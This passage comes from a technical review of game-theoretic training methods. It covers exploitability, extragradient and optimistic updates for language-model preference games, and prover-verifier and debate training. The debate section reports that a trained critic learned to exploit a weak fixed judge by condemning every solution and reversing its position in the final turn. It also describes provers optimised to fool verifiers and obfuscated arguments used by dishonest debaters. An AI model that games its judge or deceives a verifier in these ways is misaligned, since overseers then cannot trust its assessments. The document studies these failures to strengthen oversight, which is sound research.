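Maidment and colleagues found that in eight of the nine games, at least one of the two EMAgnet policies was significantly less exploitable than both baselines. The exception was plain rock-paper-scissors, where they found no significant difference between the methods. The advantage was largest in the grid versions, where most sequences of moves end in a forfeit.

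The moving average was often less exploitable than the last iterate, as expected if the parameters were circling. Plots of the policies in the grid version of rock-paper-scissors support this explanation. With an entropy bonus, the policy didn't learn to avoid forfeiting until the bonus had become weak, and then it settled near a single action. EMAgnet's policy kept cycling close to the equilibrium. EMAgnet's regularisation therefore kept the cycle small but didn't remove it. Some of EMAgnet's advantage comes from evaluating an average.

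### A fixed or a moving reference

R-NaD also moves its reference and has a stronger convergence guarantee than MMD with a fixed magnet, but it usually did worse in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. Holeček and Lisý ran both methods in other games and got mixed results. They report NashConv, which is twice the exploitability defined above.

On the small games, MMD converged faster. Thirteen-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 5-by-5 board were too large to calculate NashConv exactly, so Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO opponents against each side of a frozen policy and used the strongest. This gives a lower bound, because a better opponent might exist. After 30,000 minibatches, the bound in Goofspiel was 0.36 for R-NaD and 0.73 for MMD. In Battleship it was 1.16 for R-NaD and 1.02 for MMD, and the ranges across seeds overlapped. MMD used generic settings from Rudolph and colleagues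 in every game, so tuning might change which algorithm did better.

NashDreamer, their own method, trains either algorithm partly on games generated by a learned model of the rules. This lowered the bound to 0.17 for R-NaD in Goofspiel and to 0.82 for MMD in Battleship. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where they could calculate NashConv exactly, R-NaD with the learned model matched the final result of R-NaD alone after about a quarter as many real interactions. The versions with and without the model regularise in the same way, so these gains come from the extra generated games rather than from a change to the game dynamics.

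### Optimistic regret minimisation

Rudolph and colleagues measured the effect of an optimistic step in three of the same board games, but only in solvers that store a separate strategy for every information state. At each decision, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adds up each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, and discounted CFR gradually shrinks old totals. The "predictive" version of each method uses the latest regrets as its prediction of the next ones, just as the optimistic gradient rule uses the latest gradient to predict the next.

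These are the exploitabilities after 512 iterations:

| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.0296 | 0.0108 | 0.0162 |
| Predictive CFR | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| CFR+ | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Predictive CFR+ | 0.0006 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Predictive discounted CFR | 0.0193 | 0.0157 | 0.0040 |

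Prediction reduced the exploitability of plain CFR by a factor of 9 to 25. It made little consistent difference to CFR+ and made discounted CFR much worse, though different discount settings might change that. CFR+ and discounted CFR already limit the influence of old results, so optimism may add less to methods that do this. Extending this to PPO would be risky, because CFR's convergence guarantee is for the average strategy and these solvers have exact payoffs.

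*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the predictive step to neural networks. It trains one network on cumulative advantages and a second, which supplies the prediction, on the latest advantages. The method is optimistic and handles games with hidden information, but it minimises regret rather than following a policy gradient.

### Extragradient in a deep actor-critic method

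A limited literature search found no experiment that adds an optimistic or extragradient step to a deep policy-gradient method and measures exploitability. The closest result is in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024), which replaces the usual optimiser step in MADDPG with extragradient, nested lookahead (lookahead applied at several intervals at once), or both. In MADDPG, a critic network predicts a player's return from everyone's actions, and the player's policy follows the gradient of that prediction.

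The measure was the squared distance between the learned action probabilities and the known equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors and Matching Pennies, the baseline eventually diverged, while lookahead consistently came close to equilibrium. Extragradient was tested on rock-paper-scissors, where it did only slightly better than the baseline.

The small gain from extragradient matches the hidden-flaw game with small steps. At $h=0.01$, 100 extragradient steps remove about 0.5 per cent of the distance to equilibrium. Taking 100 ordinary steps and then moving halfway back to the starting point removes about 12 per cent, with half as many gradient evaluations.

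Sidahmed and Chavdarova also show why rewards are a poor measure of how close players are to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the baseline players' rewards levelled off because both kept choosing from the same few actions and tying. Their training looked stable, but a new opponent could have beaten them easily.

### Regularisation without a control

The deep-learning experiments that measure exploitability compare regularised methods with one another or with specialised alternatives. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same, with baselines that include PPO variants, MMD and PPG but no method with a look-ahead step. Together, these experiments are good evidence that policy-gradient players should use much stronger regularisation than the single-agent defaults, and that the choice of reference matters when most actions are bad.

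These results are weaker evidence that regularisation works by damping rotation. An entropy bonus also keeps a policy trying different actions, and it stops action probabilities from becoming so small that softmax gradients almost vanish. Either effect could lower exploitability even if the players never cycled. The EMAgnet plots do show cycling, but only in a small game.

The experiments also don't show whether any of the four updates would help a regularised player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents extragradient and regularisation as alternative ways to get last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games. But the theorems on entropy-regularised games combine the two, and *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) proves that in regularised monotone games the parameters, as well as the policies, converge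 linearly. The four rules also assume that each player has its own parameters, but in the PPO experiments one network plays both sides.

A direct test would give each player a separate network, run PPO with and without an extragradient step, and repeat the comparison at several entropy weights, including zero. Both versions would have to use the same number of gradient evaluations. The software released by Rudolph and colleagues calculates exploitability in under two minutes, so measuring it is no longer the obstacle. If the theory carries over, the extra step should help most at low entropy weights, which include PPO's usual defaults.

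## Experiments that tune language models on preference games

Research on learning from pairwise preferences has applied extragradient and optimistic steps to language models. In these games, two policies answer the same prompt, a preference model picks the better answer, and a KL term penalizes each policy for moving away from a reference model.

### The preference game

Let $P(y\succ y')$ be the probability that the preference model picks answer $y$ over answer $y'$. One of the two must win, so $P(y\succ y')+P(y'\succ y)=1$. If the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the payoff is

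$$V_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2)=P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player maximises this objective and the second minimises it. Since the two roles are interchangeable, the game has an equilibrium where both players use the same policy, so the trainer needs only one model playing against itself. With $\beta=0$, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

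Most preference training instead gives each answer a single score $r$ and assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which $P(y\succ y')$ is the logistic function of $r(y)-r(y')$. These scores can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so small errors in the data decide which answer scores highest. A policy that always gives that answer loses two thirds of its comparisons against one of the others. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any policy.

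Real preference models may be only mildly cyclic. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined PairRM, a model that compares two answers directly. On real model outputs, 1.4 per cent of triples formed a cycle, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit was off by about 3 percentage points on average.

This matters for the extra step because rotation arises when the relative merit of answers depends on the opponent. Suppose $P(y\succ y')=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(r(y)-r(y'))$. Changing the opponent then shifts every answer's chance of winning by the same amount. The relative merit of the answers stays the same, so an extragradient step ends exactly where an ordinary step would. The same holds approximately for the Bradley–Terry model when the scores are close together.

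The KL penalty damps the rotation that remains. In the ABC example, with a uniform reference policy and a separate logit for each answer, a natural-gradient step has eigenvalues $\beta\pm0.096i$ near equilibrium. With the best step size, ordinary updates halve the distance to equilibrium in about 2 steps at $\beta=0.1$, 129 at $\beta=0.01$ and 12,800 at $\beta=0.001$, where extragradient needs about 5. Stronger preferences can speed up the rotation, but its speed can't exceed 0.5 however many answers there are, so at $\beta=0.1$ ordinary updates need at most about 35 steps. These figures assume exact payoffs and no shared parameters. They suggest that look-ahead should matter mainly when the KL weight $\beta$ is well below 0.1.

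### Extragradient Preference Optimization

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt the predictive update of Cen, Wei and Chi to this game. Let $\theta$ be the list of logits, and let $P\pi$ list each answer's probability of beating an answer drawn from $\pi$. The two half-steps are

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_{t+1/2}&=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta P\pi_t,\\
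\theta_{t+1}&=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\eta P\pi_{t+1/2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Both start from $\theta_t$, and only the opponent changes.

A language model doesn't store a logit for each complete answer, so Zhou and colleagues turn each half-step into a gradient step on a regression loss:

$$\mathbb E_{y,y'}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}-\frac{P(y\succ\mu)-P(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

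The two logarithms measure how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of $y$ than that of $y'$, compared with the reference model. The regression target is the difference between the answers' probabilities of beating an opponent $\mu$, divided by $\beta$. The first half-step uses the current policy as $\mu$, and the second uses the trial policy. If the pairs come from a uniform distribution over answers, one gradient step of the right size reproduces each half-step exactly. The trainer can replace each probability with the result of a single comparison without changing the expected gradient. Many earlier methods define each new policy as the minimizer of an inner loss, then approximate it with a few gradient steps. Their proofs usually don't account for the approximation error.

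For policies with a separate logit for each answer, Zhou and colleagues prove that the last iterate satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_T)\le(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\frac{4\sigma^2\log(3|\mathcal Y|)}{\beta},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium of the regularised game, $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible answers and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in each payoff estimate. The step size $\eta$ can be at most $1/(\beta+2|\mathcal Y|+1)$. With only 100 answers and $\beta=0.1$, the first term takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Bringing the noise term down to 0.1 would take about 570 comparisons per answer in each half-step. The exact-payoff theorem of Cen, Wei and Chi has no such limit on the step size, so the dependence on $|\mathcal Y|$ may come from the proof and not from the method. Either way, the theorem gives no useful rate for a language model, where the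 number of possible answers is astronomical.

The language-model version also departs from the theorem in how it samples. Most uniformly random strings of tokens are meaningless, so Zhou and colleagues draw the pairs from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. They then apply the gradients with AdamW, a variant of Adam, using its usual momentum of 0.9.

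### Win rates with and without the second half-step

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, one as the preference model and the other as the reference policy. They then trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with $\beta=0.1$ and answers of at most 64 tokens. The most relevant baseline is online mirror descent, which takes only the first half-step. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference model.

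| Epoch | Online mirror descent | EGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| 6 | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| 8 | 71.8 | 77.4 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 75.2 |

In direct comparisons between the two best checkpoints of each method, EGPO won 56 to 58 per cent of the time.

EGPO and the baseline trained for the same number of epochs, and Zhou and colleagues describe each EGPO update as two consecutive iterations. If both iterations count towards the epoch, the two methods computed the same number of gradients. Otherwise, EGPO used twice the computation, but that wouldn't explain its lead, because it did better after five epochs than the baseline did after ten.

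It is less clear that the lead comes from cancelled rotation. At $\beta=0.1$ there should be little rotation left to cancel, and the paper's simulations are consistent with this. In random games with ten answers, EGPO's advantage in duality gap was largest at $\beta=0.01$, and online mirror descent did about as well at larger values. EGPO also led the baseline in the first epoch, when its win rate was already close to the baseline's after two epochs. Rotation slows convergence near equilibrium, so an early lead suggests that EGPO moved further per epoch, perhaps because of how the optimiser or the learning-rate warm-up handled the two half-steps. All methods used the same peak learning rate, and tuning it separately for each method would have tested this explanation.

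Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) applies magnetic mirror descent to language models without a look-ahead step. It came much closer to EGPO, which beat it only 51 to 53 per cent of the time, although MPO ran on different code and sampled its answers differently. MPO beat another baseline, Nash-MD, in direct comparisons but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. These results don't form a cycle, because MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference, although Zhou and colleagues call them non-transitive.

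Win rates, like the rewards in Sidahmed and Chavdarova's experiments, don't measure distance from equilibrium, but they do give a lower bound on the loser's duality gap. In the game without penalties, a policy's gap is 2w − 1, where w is the best opponent's win rate against it, so EGPO's 57.9 per cent win rate against the baseline means the baseline's gap was at least 0.158. The result gives no upper bound on EGPO's own gap.

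Win rates also leave out the KL penalty, which is part of the game that EGPO is meant to solve. At their best checkpoints, the two methods' win rates against the reference model differ by 4.6 percentage points. At $\beta=0.1$, an increase of only 0.46 nats in a policy's KL divergence from the reference raises its penalty by the same amount.

### Optimistic online mirror descent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, reuse each round's payoffs to predict the next round's. Their method, ONPO, keeps a base policy $\pi'_t$ alongside the policy $\pi_t$ that generates answers. With $r_t=P\pi_t$, the updates are

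$$\pi'_{t+1}\propto\pi'_t\,e^{\eta r_t},\qquad \pi_{t+1}\propto\pi'_{t+1}\,e^{\eta r_t}.$$

Eliminating the base policy gives $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+2\eta r_t-\eta r_{t-1}$, which is the optimistic rule.

The model generates pairs of answers and the preference model labels a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ in each. The trainer then minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi'(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi'(y_l)}-\frac\eta2\right)^2,$$

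first with $\pi'_t$ as the base and then with $\pi'_{t+1}$. The target $\eta/2$ is the same for every pair, but an answer that usually wins appears mostly as the winner, so averaging over pairs gives it a larger increase. Both minimisations use the same dataset. The optimistic step therefore needs a second round of optimisation but no extra answers or comparisons.

The theorem bounds the duality gap of the *averaged* policy after $T$ rounds by $4\sqrt D/T$, compared with $4\sqrt D/\sqrt T$ for the version without optimism, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence any policy can have from the starting policy. As published, the faster bound can't hold for large $D$. Suppose one answer out of a million always beats the others, which tie among themselves, and the starting policy is uniform. At the theorem's step size of $\eta=1/2$, the best answer's odds grow by a factor of only $e^{1/4}$ per round.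 After 40 rounds the averaged policy still gives that answer only about 0.25 per cent of the time, and the duality gap is above 0.99, though the published bound is 0.37.

This example is consistent with a bound proportional to $D/T$. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) prove such a bound in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* for the same update on a finite list of answers. The factor $D$ matters for language models because it is the negative log-probability of the least likely answer. If $D$ is 100 nats, a bound of $4D/T$ guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after 4,000 rounds of sampling.

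The experiments differ from the theorem in other ways. They output the last policy instead of the average. The reported values of $\eta$ range from about 67 to 200, although the theorem allows at most one half. The game has no KL penalty towards a reference model, because Zhang and colleagues could not make the terms in their proof cancel when the game included one. They rely on the penalty in each update to keep the policy from changing too quickly. The obstacle seems specific to their proof, since Cen, Wei and Chi combine optimism with a regularised game.

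Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and compared ONPO with INPO, an earlier method that uses mirror descent without optimism. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model, ONPO scored 42.8 per cent to INPO's 35.3 with Mistral, and 48.6 to 44.2 with Llama. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, ONPO scored higher than INPO with Mistral, 29.7 to 25.3, but lower with Llama, 36.4 to 37.0.

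INPO and ONPO differ in more than the optimistic step. INPO's game also includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, and removing that penalty could raise win rates by itself. ONPO also optimises twice on each dataset, and after three rounds of data its output policy contains four steps of updates, compared with three for INPO. A fairer control would remove the reference penalty from INPO and let it take the additional step. The benchmarks use a single fixed opponent, so they don't measure how exploitable either policy is.

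### The proximal-point method

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies whose answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network. They start from Online IPO, which samples two answers from the current policy and applies a regression loss like EGPO's. They show that, up to scaling and clipping, its sampled gradient equals a basic policy-gradient estimate that uses each answer as the baseline for the other. The regression losses in this literature are therefore closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than they look.

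They prove that this method converges if the KL weight is large enough, under regularity conditions on the network. To remove the requirement on the KL weight, they add a second penalty that pulls the policy towards its own earlier version. Each outer round approximately solves the game

$$\max_\pi\min_\mu\ V_\beta(\pi,\mu)-\frac\beta\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)+\frac\beta\eta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_k),$$

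where $\pi_k$ is the previous round's policy. This is a proximal point step. If the trainer solves each round exactly, the divergence from equilibrium falls by a factor of at least $1+\eta/2$ per round. A smaller $\eta$ makes each round's game easier but requires more rounds.

The combined method converges for any $\beta$ up to 1, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. For policies with one logit per answer, the proof's lower bound on how fast the inner training progresses can include a factor of about $e^{-6/\beta}$, which is $e^{-600}$ at $\beta=0.01$. The theorem covers sampled gradients and shared parameters, which most results on policy-gradient games leave out, but it can't be used to estimate how long a real run should take.

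The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the outer rounds with a moving average of the network's parameters, much as EMAgnet does in card games. It weights the penalty for diverging from this average ten times as heavily as the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Tiapkin and colleagues measured exploitability in the regularised game on small problems. In rock-paper-scissors with $\beta=0.01$, both EGPO and Nash Prox were more stable than Online IPO, with EGPO doing better early in training and Nash Prox later. The plots show results against gradient evaluations, so they count both of EGPO's half-steps. The researchers then trained small neural networks on randomly generated games with 100 answers, over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox was the least exploitable, and they found that EGPO's extra step was not enough to stabilise training. This is the most direct evidence on whether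 extragradient keeps its advantage when neural networks replace tabular policies, and it is discouraging, although it comes from one family of games and one network design.

The language-model experiment used Gemma-3-4B and about 80,000 prompts. Nash Prox beat Online IPO in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, plus or minus 1.7 points. The judge was a larger model not used in training, which makes this a stricter test than EGPO's, which used the same preference model for training and judging. Swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict in about 40 per cent of cases, and Tiapkin and colleagues excluded those.

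Online IPO is the right control, since it is essentially Nash Prox without the moving-average anchor. But Nash Prox had one more hyperparameter to tune, so its grid had 27 settings instead of 9. The selected setting for Online IPO had a KL weight of 0.01 towards the reference model, while Nash Prox used 0.001 towards the reference and 0.01 towards the moving average. The total strength was almost the same, so the improvement probably comes more from where the penalty pulls the policy than from how strongly it pulls.

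Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of this experiment because they estimated that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. They attribute this to the published code, which repeatedly moves the optimiser's state out of memory and back. A better implementation could avoid most of these transfers, but each update would still need a second round of sampling. EGPO's loss, as written, requires three answers and two comparisons per prompt for each half-step, so a full update requires six answers and four comparisons.

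### Robust and inference-time versions

Ahmed and colleagues apply the optimistic rule to a game with an uncertain preference model. An adversary chooses both the competing policy and a set of preference probabilities within a fixed distance of the estimated ones. Another player adjusts the penalty for moving away from the estimate. For a finite set of answers, they prove that the average iterate's duality gap in this penalized game falls like $1/T$.

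Ahmed and colleagues' language-model version replaces the exact updates with one sampled policy-gradient step per policy. On a summarisation task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three outside judges preferred its summaries to those of a non-robust baseline in five of six comparisons (win rates of 57.7 to 73.2 per cent), and the sixth was close to a tie. Ahmed and colleagues say none of their experiments verifies the guarantees. The comparisons test the adversarial preferences, not the optimistic update. In their smallest experiment, even the non-robust baseline uses optimistic steps.

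Hosseini and colleagues do no training. For each prompt, they sample $N$ answers from a fixed model, fill in an $N\times N$ table of predicted preferences, and find an equilibrium over those answers with either a linear program or the same optimistic update as ONPO. Because a policy here is only $N$ probabilities, the algorithm can return the average policy that the theorem describes. They report large improvements over the base model on three datasets, and a win rate matching that of fine-tuned models on one of them.

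The remaining error comes from the sampled answers and the preference model. The bound on this error is proportional to the preference model's error times a coverage term, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the least likely answer. If that probability is one in a million and the preference error is 0.1, the theorem requires about 12 million samples, and the bound is still far above 1. The equilibrium among the sampled answers can be exact and still lose to a good answer that the model rarely produces.

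### Why debate is harder than the preference game

Because the preference game is symmetric, one trial copy of the model represents both players' next moves. A prover and a verifier have different tasks and rewards, so both need trial updates before either can compute its gradient at the trial point.

Each answer in the preference game is also a single turn, written without seeing the opponent's answer, so eight answers to a prompt give 28 pairs to compare. Eight debates give only eight verdicts, because each speech replies to a particular transcript and can't be reused in another. Zhang and colleagues outline a multi-turn version of ONPO but leave it for future work, because it requires estimating how each intermediate turn affects the final preference.

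The preference model also stays fixed, so an answer's payoff changes only when the policy changes, and a look-ahead step tries to anticipate that change. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns too, so the same argument can win at one step and lose at the next.

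## How debaters and provers have been trained so far

None of the training runs below used an optimistic, extragradient, consensus or symplectic update. The researchers used standard optimisers and worked mostly on the rules of the game. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on two toy problems. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained small networks and then language models. Two projects from 2026 trained language models to debate, one on competition mathematics and the other on reading comprehension. Guan and Hou (2026) describe the reading comprehension project in *When Debate Fails*.

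| Task | Players | Update and schedule | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a bit | Two small networks | Adam, 5 verifier steps per prover step | Unreliable without tuning |
| Finding a plus sign | Two small networks | Adam, 1 verifier step per 1 to 15 prover steps | Verifier's robustness fluctuates |
| Comparing graphs | Graph networks | PPO, run separately for each player | Three of four protocols don't improve |
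| Checking code | GPT-4o provers, GPT-4o-mini verifiers | Eight rounds of expert iteration | Verifier accepts too few programs |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters, fixed Llama 3.1 8B judge | Plain policy gradient, 512 debates per step | Critic exploits the judge |
| Reading comprehension | Llama prover and estimator, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 5 estimator updates per prover update | Little learning |

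### A prover that can differentiate its verifier

In the game that Anil and colleagues designed, a verifier receives a yes-or-no problem and a message from the prover. The verifier's loss is the negative log probability it assigns to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative log probability the verifier assigns to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. So the players cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

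The messages are either lists of real numbers or tokens that the software treats as continuous when it computes gradients. The prover's gradient therefore passes through the verifier, as a GAN generator's passes through the discriminator, and all four update rules could have been used without policy-gradient estimates. Anil and colleagues chose Adam with alternating updates. They cited an analysis that found simple alternating steps did as well as more sophisticated algorithms in adversarial games, and left methods from GAN research to future work. The choice was reasonable, especially since they also smoothed the verifier's labels, which acts like an entropy bonus and adds some damping. But the analysis they cited concerns minimax problems, and this game is adversarial only when the correct answer is no.

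In the first task, the prover sees a random bit and sends one of 16 tokens. It can't send token 1 if the bit is 0, or token 0 if the bit is 1. The verifier has to guess the bit from the token, and the prover can fool it unless the verifier accepts only token 1. In the second task, a small image contains a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover's message tells it where to look. The prover always argues for the same colour.

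Anil and colleagues then stress-tested the verifiers in two ways. They froze each verifier and kept training the prover against it, and they separately optimised the messages directly, without a prover network. Both tests approximate a best-responding opponent, so they come close to measuring exploitability. The table gives results for verifiers trained in the game and for verifiers trained with a prover that always helped.

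| Task and opponent | Recall, both kinds of training | Precision, trained in the game | Precision, trained with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit, further-trained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bit, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus sign, further-trained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus sign, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The "precision" figures are probably specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects. The paper's table captions use the word "specificity", and a verifier with perfect recall can't have zero precision, because it accepts every true "yes" case. On either reading, training against an adversary produced a verifier that was very hard to fool, and training with a helper produced one that accepted anything.

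These scores come from the best points in training. In the bit task, training stopped once the frozen verifier's scores reached 1. In the image task, the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training", so Anil and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four random seeds. Gradient training therefore produced a robust verifier at some point, but the scores don't show whether it would have stayed robust. Players circling an equilibrium would produce this kind of fluctuation, but so could noise or the training schedule, which increased the prover's number of steps over time.

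### A verifier that learns to reject

Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In their first task, the verifier decides whether two graphs of about ten vertices are the same apart from the order of the vertices. They trained each player with PPO on its own reward, treating the other player as part of the environment. They compared four protocols, and only the one with a single prover and several rounds of questions produced an accurate verifier.

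They attribute this mainly to the task. A verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. This strategy is impossible if the protocol doesn't let the verifier send messages, and it is harder to learn with two provers. A flat learning curve can therefore mean that the protocol gave the players nothing useful to learn, whichever optimiser was used.

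The second task is to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. Half of the programs contain a subtle bug, and the median bug changes only seven characters. Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models by *expert iteration*, in which the models play the game, the trainer fine-tunes them on the successful transcripts, and the process repeats. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and the best two improved accuracy by around 11 per cent.

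In the debate protocol and for the verifier trained alone, a low acceptance rate fell further during training. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the fine-tuning data included only transcripts in which the verifier was right. A small calculation suggests that this filter preserves a bias more than it creates one. Suppose half the programs are correct and a verifier that knows nothing accepts 10 per cent of them at random. It correctly accepts 5 per cent of all programs and correctly rejects 45 per cent, so acceptances still make up 10 per cent of the kept transcripts. Nothing pulls the rate back towards one half, and if fine-tuning exaggerates the more common verdict, the rate falls further.

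Their remedy replaces the verifier's verdict with the true label in some transcripts. In the same example, replacing it in half of the transcripts raises acceptances to 37 per cent of the kept data. In the experiments, the remedy largely prevented the collapse and improved every protocol's worst-case performance, though some protocols lost a little average accuracy. This failure came from how the trainer selected data, and a different game optimiser would not have fixed it.

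Expert iteration would also tend to hide rotation. Each round restarted from the original models and fine-tuned them on transcripts from all earlier rounds, so the new players imitated a mixture of past ones, much like averaging over training steps. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that they did not use the more advanced training methods they describe, which include updates where one player accounts for how the other will respond and an adversary that searches for the hardest inputs. These methods do not include any of the four rules in its basic form.

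They also summarise two projects from 2024. Kirchner and colleagues trained language models in the 2021 prover-verifier game over several rounds of reinforcement learning. Their helpful prover became more accurate and their verifier more robust to attack, though they mainly wanted to know whether people could follow the solutions. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on question answering with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Training made the judge more accurate in debate, but not when a single model argued alone.

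### A critic that overwhelms the judge

In 2026 a team trained debaters on the harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. In a longer version, the proposer then rebuts the critic, who gives a final response. The debaters started from Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, and was kept fixed during training.

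The update was a plain policy gradient. Each step used 64 questions with eight debates per question, and the trainer compared each role's reward with that role's average on the same question. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

The team compared debate with two single-player baselines. One rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers, which should give the best result any judge could achieve. The other, called consultancy, had the judge assess the solution without a critic. With the weak judge, proposal accuracy under both debate versions rose to between the two baselines. With the Qwen model as the judge, the four methods gave similar results, and that judge already distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start.

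The judge's verdicts became less reliable while the proposals improved. After about 50 training steps with the longer debate, the weak judge rejected many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer debate, it often agreed with the proposer at first, then reversed itself in the final turn. The same thing happened more gradually with the stronger judge.

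The proposer could keep improving because its update depends more on the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions than on the overall acceptance rate. Suppose 80 per cent of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. The judge is right 84 per cent of the time, and a correct solution is 50 percentage points more likely to be accepted than an incorrect one. If the critic then drives the two acceptance rates down to 30 and 5 per cent, the judge is right only 43 per cent of the time, but correct solutions still have a 25-point advantage.

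These numbers are only an illustration, and the signal would fade if the critic won completely. If the judge accepted 5 per cent of solutions regardless of quality, about two thirds of the groups of eight debates would contain no acceptances. The rewards within each of those groups would be identical, so the proposer would get no gradient from them.

The results come from a single random seed. The team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than for consultancy. It did not test how much an instruction to seek the truth contributed, or include a baseline with an untrained critic. A related result, unpublished when the team described its runs, suggested that an untrained critic may work better than a trained one. If that holds up, the best version of this method has only one learning player, so there is no rotation for a new update rule to remove.

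### An estimator and prover that barely learn

Guan and Hou trained models in **prover-estimator debate**, a more elaborate protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and the players repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a judge to check. The protocol is designed to defeat *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim so that everyone knows there is a flaw somewhere but nobody can find it.

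The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long passages. The prover and estimator began as copies of the same Llama model and were trained separately. Two commercial models served as the judge. The players held three debates on each question in a batch. The estimator was updated at every iteration, using supervised learning to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. The prover was updated at every fifth iteration with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same question, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

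With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its calibration remained noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5.

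Guan and Hou state in their abstract that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator or to uninformative equilibria, but their measurements don't support this. The prover's policy hardly moved from its starting point, so it had not converged to an exploit, and they write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations, but the results section doesn't contain one.

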